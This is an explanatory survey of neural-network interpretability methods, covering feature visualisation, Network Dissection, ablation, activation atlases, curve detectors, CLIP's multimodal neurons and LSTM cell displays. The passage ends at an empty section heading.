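A generator network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over codes instead of pixels. Their generator, G, had learned to take 4,096 activations from CaffeNet's sixth layer and redraw the photograph that caused them, and its training also rewarded realistic images. They looked for

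arg max a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where y is the code and λ is 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The gradient runs from the neuron back to the image, then through the generator to the code, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so the search can adjust an object as a whole.

The images were far more realistic than earlier ones, but a complete table lamp might mean either that the neuron responds to whole lamps or only that the generator always draws whole objects. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the quarters for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the photographs for the third. They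 used the same generator throughout. The images for altered categories came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, so the generator doesn't force normal layout, colour and sharpness on every image. It could still add smaller details. It also drew human and animal faces badly, and its images were worse for networks built differently from CaffeNet.

Some output neurons gave odd images, such as a school bus at the edge of the frame. Only about 2 percent of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the whole bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved those photographs into a new category and retrained the network. The neuron for the new category then produced whole buses with wheels and windows, which suggests that the odd image reflected the training data rather than a fault in the method.

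Optimised images can also suggest experiments. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches without birds, which suggested that the network associated branches with birds. The researchers confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph and finding that the network's caption still mentioned one.

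Neuroscientists have also adopted the approach. The Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* (2026) describes how Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce used the responses of cells in the primate visual system to shape generated images and find the stimuli that excite those cells most.

### Natural images and the influence of the prior

A stronger prior makes the image look more natural, but more of the image then comes from the prior. *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods along a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to real dataset examples. Random transformations and penalties on high frequencies lie between the two, and generators are closer to the dataset end.

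If a neuron responds only to shiny green skin, a search with a weak prior might cover the image with scattered patches of skin, which looks strange but is accurate. A generator might draw a complete pepper with a stalk, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the stalk matters. Weak priors cause a different error, because they let in patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. It therefore makes sense to compare images made with different priors and put more trust in the features they share.

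### The 2017 procedure

*Feature Visualization* presented a method for making clear images without a generator. Its main change was to search over waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform calculates a number, called a coefficient, for each wave. In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, so the method scales the coefficients roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency.

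Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with ten times the frequency then grows a hundred times more slowly, because the scaling applies once when the gradient reaches the coefficient and again when the coefficient goes back into the image. The scaling changes the route of the search, and so which peak it is likely to reach. It is not a penalty, because it leaves the activation for any given image unchanged. High-frequency detail can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

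The procedure for one channel is as follows. The number of steps, the learning rate and the transformations are the published ones.

1. Create a small random complex number for every wave, with a separate set for each of three colour components. These numbers, z, are what the search will adjust.
2. Multiply each number by 1/f. For the wave with f = 0, use the lowest non-zero frequency instead, to avoid dividing by zero.
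3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives an image with three values per pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's three values by a 3×3 matrix L to get red, green and blue. Calculate L beforehand as the Cholesky factor of the colour covariance in the training images, so that LLᵀ equals that covariance. The search can then adjust three uncorrelated components, although the colours in photographs are correlated.
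5. Bring every value into the range from 0 to 1, for example with a sigmoid function.
6. Transform the image at random. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side, shift it by up to 16 pixels, and scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop off the padding.
7. Convert the pixel values to the scale that the network expects, run the network, and average the chosen channel's activations over all positions.
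8. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to z, and update z with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a standard version of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size for each number separately.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 until there have been 2,560 updates, with new random transformations each time. Then run steps 2 to 5 once more to get the finished image.

Because step 6 changes at every repetition, the search favours images that excite the channel after a slight shift, rotation or change of size.

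To show more of what a channel responds to, the procedure can optimise several images together and add a diversity term. For each image, it calculates a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum over all positions of the first channel's activation times the second's. The table records which channels fire together but not where, so moving a texture to another corner barely changes it. The diversity term is

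−Σ (G₁ · G₂) / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖)

summed over all pairs of images. Maximising it pushes the tables apart.

The ordinary optimised image for one channel showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included one with upward curves and some without eyes, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this, and even included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. For another channel, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, which don't seem to share one idea. Optimising for diversity can also introduce details, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the channel.

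In March 2018 Google announced Lucid, a free software library for making these images, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid grew out of the DeepDream code and came with notebooks that ran in a web browser without installation.

### Larger networks and vision transformers

The images in *Feature Visualization* came from InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Later classifiers are often deeper, and many are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhu and Cangelosi ran a similar Fourier search on four networks, from MobileNet, with about 4 million weights, to a vision transformer with about 86 million. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug". MobileNet tended to repeat the object many times, while the transformer's images were diffuse, with no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger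 networks give more abstract images, but their only transformer was also their largest network, so either its size or its design could explain the difference.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method on a vision transformer's output neurons and measured far more high-frequency content in the resulting images than in photographs. Older networks such as VGG didn't have this problem. The researchers think scaling the frequencies is not enough to limit fine detail in very deep networks.

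Their method, MACO, fixes the frequency content outright. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The choice draws on experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

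Fel and colleagues optimised images to excite one network's output neurons, then showed them to six other classifiers. When the images were optimised for ResNetV2, the other classifiers named the intended category for 82 to 97 percent of images made with MACO and 20 to 64 percent of images made with the 2017 method.

Fel and colleagues also measured the trade-off between realism and the category's score. On one vision transformer, they removed the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant parts of the image. The score rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic, and their FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real ones, rose from 211 to 324.5. They acknowledge that a realistic image may not be a good explanation. If a neuron responds to a pattern with unusual frequencies, MACO can't reproduce that pattern properly.

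### Matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes about 50 real reference images and records how each channel's activations vary across positions. It then searches for an image whose channels have a similar spread of values, regardless of position, rather than one that maximises the activation.

For example, suppose a channel has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 at four positions in the generated image, and the reference images typically have values of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them in order, so the 0.9 gets a target of 1.0, the 0.5 gets 0.3, the 0.2 gets 0.1 and the 0.1 gets 0. The search then reduces the squared differences between the activations and their targets. An image with twenty dog ears would have many more high values than a photograph of a dog, so matching the reference values discourages the repeated fragments common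 in older methods.

For a hidden neuron, the references are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron. Without this weighting, the image for a neuron that detects beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

Görgün and colleagues made images for ImageNet categories and compared the methods in three ways. They checked whether the visualised network itself assigned the image to the right category. They calculated FID. And they asked whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picked the right category name. These are the results for ResNet50:

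| Method | Network picks the right category | FID (lower is closer to real images) | CLIP picks the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses statistics of the network's features. Both it and VITAL have an advantage on FID because they work partly by matching such statistics. The CLIP result is more independent, and VITAL came close to real photographs on that measure. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods.

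MACO did much worse here than in Fel and colleagues' own tests, even though the network that judged the images was also the one used to generate them. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and when Görgün and colleagues made larger MACO images, the first figure fell from 29.4 to 2.1 percent. Scores like these depend heavily on the settings, so the methods may differ less when each uses its best settings.

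Görgün and colleagues also tested 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50, comparing generated images with the 50 real images that excited each neuron most. A score of 0.5 means that a generated image excites the neuron more than a real one half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The 2017 method and MACO try to maximise activation, but their images usually excited the neuron less than its best real examples did. The limits that make the images readable probably explain much of this shortfall.

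None of these tests checks whether the neuron uses everything in its image, and VITAL's category images may show things the neuron doesn't use. VITAL normally makes these images by matching random photographs from the category, without using the category's score or the estimates of contribution, so the output neuron's weights have no effect on the image. When Görgün and colleagues added the contribution estimates for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept little apart from the cap and its colouring. The complete mushroom is easier for a person to recognise, but the cap is probably closer to what the neuron responds to.

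## Measuring and cataloguing neurons in vision models, 2013–2021

Zeiler and Fergus had displayed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each channel and left readers to judge what the patches had in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) presented the same kind of display for randomly chosen directions in activation space, and the images for each direction looked just as similar to one another.

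"Intriguing properties of neural networks" ranked images by the activation of a single neuron, and also by a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. The network had not trained on any of these images. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random weighting shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs.

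Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in a layer's whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. If so, a catalogue of neurons would be arbitrary, because any other set of directions would do equally well. However, they judged the images by eye and did not count how many neurons and how many random directions gave a coherent set. Similar photographs also produce similar activations, which is a reason to expect any direction's top images to look alike. If a photograph of a white dog scores highest in some direction, other photographs of white dogs will probably score highly too.

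### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They merged five labelled image datasets into one, called Broden, and added a colour name for every pixel. Broden covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, such as "black", "leg" and "cat".

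To score a channel, they ran the network on every image and found the threshold that the channel's activation exceeded at only 0.5 percent of positions. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the region M where the activation passed the threshold. They then compared M with the region L that people had labelled with a given concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

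IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over the dataset. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The channel's label is the highest-scoring concept, provided its score is above 0.04.

Suppose a channel marks 500 pixels, lamps cover 2,000 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both regions. Together the two regions cover 500 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. This channel would count as a lamp detector, although four fifths of the pixels it marks are not lamps and it misses 95 percent of the lamp pixels.

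The cut-off is low partly because each channel marks so few pixels. If a concept filled 10 percent of all pixels, a channel that fired only on that concept would still score no more than about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The score is therefore better for comparing layers or networks than for showing that a single channel reliably detects a concept.

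They also checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images for each channel, with the most activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For 194 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer, raters agreed with a description that people had written in an earlier study. Raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for those channels, and a second group of raters accepted 91 percent of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few names for simple shapes. A channel can only match a concept in the dataset, so the method labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

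A common score let researchers compare networks. ResNet had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising the objects in it. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768, many more detectors appeared, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

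### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used the same score to test the claim that neurons are no better than random directions. They multiplied the activations of the 256 channels in the scene network's fifth layer by a random rotation matrix, Q, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so no information is lost, and a network that used the rotated layer could classify every image exactly as before.

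A layer with two neurons illustrates how rotation affects the labels. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 on dogs and 0 on cars, and neuron B the reverse. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2.

| | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Photograph of a car | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The first new channel does not distinguish dogs from cars, but the second still responds selectively to cars. With 256 channels, the mixing is far more thorough.

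The rotated layer matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the original. If random directions were as interpretable as neurons, the two layers should have matched about the same number. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer only partway, using fractional powers of the rotation matrix Q, the number of matches fell as the rotation increased.

This is better evidence than the rows of images from 2013, because it covers a whole layer and uses labels that people had assigned beforehand. The two results could both be correct. A few top images may resemble one another even if the top 0.5 percent of positions contain a mixture of things, and only the larger sample would show the mixture. But the rotation test compares neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen set might match more concepts than the neurons do. Later researchers hoped to find such a set with sparse autoencoders.

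The test also shows that a layer's interpretability can change without affecting accuracy, since the rotated layer supports the same classifications. Bau and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary training when they used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's representation, so that concepts no longer line up with individual neurons.

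### Whether selective neurons matter more

A neuron may match a concept without the network relying on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this using a measure of how strongly a neuron prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that fires for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

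"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" (2018) set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured how much the network's test loss increased. It compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the unit responded to one class than to the others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to increase the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective channels again mattered no more than others.

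Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively, and found that networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. They then trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to removal and their channels less selective, which fits the drop in detectors that Bau and colleagues had seen. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective neurons, or finding optimal inputs for single neurons, may be misleading.

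The result may not extend that far, because preferring one class is different from responding to one feature. A neuron that detects curves will fire for clocks, plates and car wheels, so its class selectivity is low even if its function is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment that did, in which removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference.

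Overall accuracy can also hide the damage from removing a channel. If the removal lowers accuracy on one class out of 1,000 by 10 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units matter for particular classes. For example, a snow unit helped a scene classifier recognise ski resorts.

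Another problem is that redundant neurons can compensate for the one removed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study whose results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when units were removed one at a time, but suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial when many were removed together. The paper also points out that removing a neuron after training doesn't show how well the network would have learned without it.

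The ablations still show that a strong class preference doesn't make a neuron important, but they don't cast doubt on what the pictures show about when the neuron fires.

### Joining pictures to attribution

Ablation requires a new run of the network for every neuron removed. Attribution is a faster estimate of how much each neuron contributed to one particular answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple form of it:

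contribution to class c = a · ∂S_c/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and S_c is the score for class c. If a neuron that detects floppy ears has an activation of 4, and small increases in that activation raise the "Labrador retriever" score at a rate of 0.5 per unit, the neuron's estimated contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the score isn't a linear function of the activations. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 4, and the score is their sum, capped at 4. A small change to either activation leaves the score at 4, so both gradients are zero and both neurons get a contribution of 0, though together they produced the whole score.

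*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines attribution with a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each activation with an optimised image for that neuron and sorts the pairs by activation. The activations at one position in a photograph of a dog become a row of pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur. In the interactive version, a reader can select a position in the photograph to see which classes it supported, or select a channel to see where it fired, which channels in the layer below contributed to it, and which classes it made more likely.

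The essay uses pictures instead of words because words lose detail. For instance, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

A layer has tens of thousands of activations for a single photograph, too many to read, so the essay uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate them as the sum of a few groups. Each group has a map of positions and a mixture of channels that tend to fire together at those positions. The groups describe only that photograph, so a different photograph needs a new calculation.

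These displays depend on two assumptions that the essay questions. The first is that a neuron represents roughly the same thing whenever it fires. This fails for a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because a picture of a cat would poorly explain its activation on a car. The second is that attribution is reliable. The essay presents attribution as most reliable between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and less reliable across many layers. An explanation that traces a decision back through the whole network is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test.

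### Maps of a whole layer

A semantic dictionary describes one image at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer represents. They argued that neurons rarely act alone, and compared neurons to letters and the combinations that occur in practice to words. An activation atlas therefore displays these combinations rather than an optimised image for every neuron.

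1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. From each image, record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gives a million vectors, each with perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Lay out the vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the original vectors that fall within each cell.
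4. For each average vector, optimise an image that produces activations pointing in the same direction.
5. For every vector, estimate its contribution to each of the 1,000 class scores by attribution. Average these estimates within each cell and label the cell with the class it supports most.

Cells can also vary in size to show how many vectors they contain.

Step 4 needs a slight change to the usual objective. Writing v for the average vector and h for the activations that the image produces, the ordinary choice would be to maximise h·v. Carter and colleagues maximised

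(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. Take v = (1, 0) and n = 2. An image with activations of (4, 4) has a higher h·v than an image with activations of (3, 0), by 4 to 3. But the first is 45 degrees away from v, so its score falls to 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the second keeps its score of 3. The search therefore prefers an image that matches the combination over one that merely activates everything strongly.

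In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads lead into fur, then legs and feet on the ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. Text is on the other side of the map, with people above the text. Some concepts merge between layers. Sand and water are separate in the middle layer, where both support the class "sandbar". A later layer combines them in a single region.

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compared two classes, and used them to devise experiments. In a comparison of "great white shark" with "grey whale", one image on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it classified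 the photograph as "baseball".

Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The network's answer changed to the predicted class in about two in five cases, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also compared the patches with random noise, to check that the patches weren't just covering up evidence for the original class. These results support the atlas more strongly than its appearance does, because the researchers used it to predict correctly how the network would respond to new images. However, they had selected promising comparisons, and many others yield no such patch.

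Another patch, which added noodles to a frying pan, was less effective but still made the network more likely to answer "wok". Olah notes in *Introducing Activation Atlases* that noodles are correlated with the right answer but don't make a pan a wok.

An atlas is less suitable for studying any particular neuron. Averaging can create combinations that no image produced. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), its picture will show a blend based on their average, (2, 2). Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice of grid size can hide important features in this way. The layout also depends on the settings of the UMAP algorithm, and similar concepts appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. An atlas is built only from combinations that occur in the sample, although Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

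### A web page for every neuron

Making these pictures took time and computing power, and researchers had no easy way to show one another the neurons they were discussing. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the main layers of several vision models, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another.

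According to the site's description, quoted in Analytics India Magazine, visitors chose a location in a model and a technique for viewing it. A neuron's page showed an optimised image and the dataset images that strongly activated the neuron. The site also had plots of neurons' responses to families of synthetic images, and a diagram of each model's layers for navigation (InfoQ, 2020).

Each neuron had its own web address, which made claims easier to check. The announcement gives the example of a researcher who thinks that neuron 447 in InceptionV1's layer 4c detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. With links to all three neurons, readers could inspect them and know which version of the network the researcher meant. OpenAI reported that Microscope cut the time to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that producing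 the pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

OpenAI says this quick access also helped its researchers discover high-low frequency detectors, neurons that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, these neurons often fire at object boundaries, but also where the detail changes and there is no boundary. A viewer who saw only a few examples at object boundaries could easily have mistaken the neurons for boundary detectors.

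It is unclear whether Microscope is still running in late 2026. OpenAI's announcement has no notice that the site has closed or moved, but that doesn't mean it still works. A separate community-made site covers InceptionV1. Its pages, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, show an optimised image, the ten ImageNet images with the highest activations, and a crop of the region in each that contributed most. The site describes these as evidence for interpreting a neuron, not as definitive labels.

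### Testing a curve detector

Examples can suggest what a neuron detects, but confirming it takes more work. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a group of ten InceptionV1 neurons that seemed to respond to curves at different angles. They claimed that curves cause the neurons to fire, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neurons have no important second function, and that the group covers all orientations. The study was part of Circuits, a project to explain how InceptionV1 works by studying its neurons and the connections between them.

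They studied neuron 379 in layer 3b in the most detail. Its optimised images always contained curves, even with a diversity term that makes the images differ from each other. But optimised images show only what produces the highest activations, so they also sampled random dataset images from across the neuron's whole range. They used the neuron's value before the ReLU, which distinguishes images that almost activate it from images that strongly inhibit it.

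| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or at slightly the wrong angle |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines, or no curve at all |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle |

Many of the images that activated neuron 379 most strongly were of clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To find out, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the neuron. This attribution needs no approximation because the relationship is exactly linear before the ReLU. A picture of the contributing features showed the curve within the image.

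Next, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at opposing angles. The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, and at high activations nearly every image was a curve. High activations are rare, however, because the neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly.

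To decide how much the weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. If a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9 percent of cases and 500 in 0.1 percent, the weak activations are 90 times as common but contribute only 1.8 times as much to the neuron's average (0.9 versus 0.5). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of neuron 379's activity.

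The researchers explain this large remainder as noise and subtle curves that the labeller missed, and their attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated". Their explanation would be more convincing if several people outside the project had labelled the same images. The claim that the neuron has no important second function is therefore less secure than the claim that it detects curves.

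A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. When the researchers rotated dataset images, each neuron's response peaked at its preferred angle and fell on either side, and as one neuron stopped firing another started. Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew artificial curves, varying both angle and curvature. Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference to the responses.

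To test whether neuron 379 would respond to any shape containing a line in the right orientation, the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neuron responded when either line was parallel to part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled the curve. Its response grew as they rounded off the corner. This supports the idea that the neuron prefers curves, although straight edges also excite it somewhat. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

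The evidence is persuasive because each method covers a gap left by another. The drawings, for example, isolate one property at a time. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves. They then built their own artificial network to detect curves the same way, which is a demanding test of whether they had understood the method.

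Curves are unusually easy to study, though, because they are simple to draw and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. The same procedure would be much harder for a neuron that responds to dog snouts, for example. The ten curve neurons also left gaps in the angles they covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that did not correspond to single neurons. In 2026 researchers reopened the question of how to interpret InceptionV1's neurons.

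### Neurons that respond to people and ideas

Some neurons in CLIP, the image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, respond to the same subject in very different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that fires for photographs of a person in the costume, drawings of the character, and images of related words. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov noticed it while looking through dataset examples. Goh told Axios that most of CLIP's neurons showed some evidence of this behaviour (*Seeing like an AI*, 2021).

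CLIP's neurons have been compared to cells recorded in people's brains in a 2005 study. One of those cells responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name. The result recalled a 1960s idea that the brain might have a "grandmother cell", a single cell for recognising one's grandmother. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, researchers now consider that idea outdated. Goh and colleagues found CLIP neurons for a few famous people and characters, such as Lady Gaga, but CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons.

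An ordinary optimised image for such a neuron may show a face but leave out the drawings and text. Goh developed faceted feature visualisation, which produces separate images for different kinds of content. He and Petrov also added CLIP to Microscope so others could look up its neurons.

If the written word for an object activates the same neurons as the object, writing that word on something else might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this and confirmed that text in an image could mislead the model. They called these typographic attacks. As with the baseball and the whale, researchers suspected a failure after looking at the network's internal features and then produced it on purpose.

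Some CLIP neurons combined subjects in more troubling ways. Fortune (2021) reported that a "Middle East" neuron also fired for images and words associated with terrorism, that an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and that another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These names are the researchers' summaries of what the neurons responded to. A shared neuron is a good reason to look for bias, but measuring bias requires checking how CLIP's outputs change, because other neurons may strengthen or cancel the association.

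Goh and colleagues also studied images that activated neurons less strongly. For neurons that seemed to represent Donald Trump, regions of the world and mental health, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images from different activation levels. He found that strongly negative values before the ReLU often had a clear meaning of their own. Some neurons also responded to noticeably different things at medium and high activations, so their top examples would have been a poor guide to much of what activated them.

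## Looking at neurons in language models, 2015–2022

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which were single characters in early models and words or parts of words in later ones. Each neuron has an activation at every token, so the usual way to display a neuron is to print a passage and colour each token by the neuron's activation there. If the model reads from left to right, that activation depends only on the token and the text before it. Unlike a list of the words that most activate the neuron, a coloured passage also shows where its activation is low.

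### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used this display on LSTMs, the leading type of language network before transformers. An LSTM carries a set of memory cells from one character to the next and updates each one like this:

c(now) = f · c(before) + i · g

Here g is a proposed new value between −1 and 1. The "gates" f and i lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. One can easily design a cell that tracks quotation marks. At an opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so the cell's value becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so the value stays at 1. At the closing mark, both gates are 0, so the value returns to 0.

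It was unclear whether training on real text would find such a solution. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured passages by the value of one cell at a time. One cell did switch on inside quotation marks. Another started each line with a high value that fell with every character until the next line began. Others switched on inside comments or the brackets after an "if", or grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. The training procedure could only learn directly from connections up to 100 characters long, but the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230.

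These were selected examples. Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of cells behaved in ways a person could interpret.

The networks' predictions offer some indirect support. Karpathy and colleagues found that the LSTM was much better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters at predicting line breaks in the novel, which come about every 70 characters, and closing braces in the code. The LSTM must therefore have kept track of something like line length, but showing that it relied on this particular cell would have required an ablation.

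### Searching from a phrase

Looking through cells one at a time is slow and misses patterns that involve several cells. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that starts from the text instead. It draws every hidden state (a neuron, in this report's terms) as a line running along the sentence. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3. The tool finds the neurons that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase, then searches a large dataset for other stretches of text where the same neurons are on. Stretches that share more of these neurons rank higher. The user sees the 50 best matches, which can carry labels such as parts of speech.

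On a network trained to predict the next word in newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases, although the network had never been taught grammar. Single neurons were rarely readable in text, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They were easier to read in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one neuron could switch on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when the progression resolved. Strobelt and colleagues attribute this to the more regular structure of the music. The same explanation fits Karpathy's cells, since quotation marks and indentation are among the most regular things in a text.

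### The sentiment neuron

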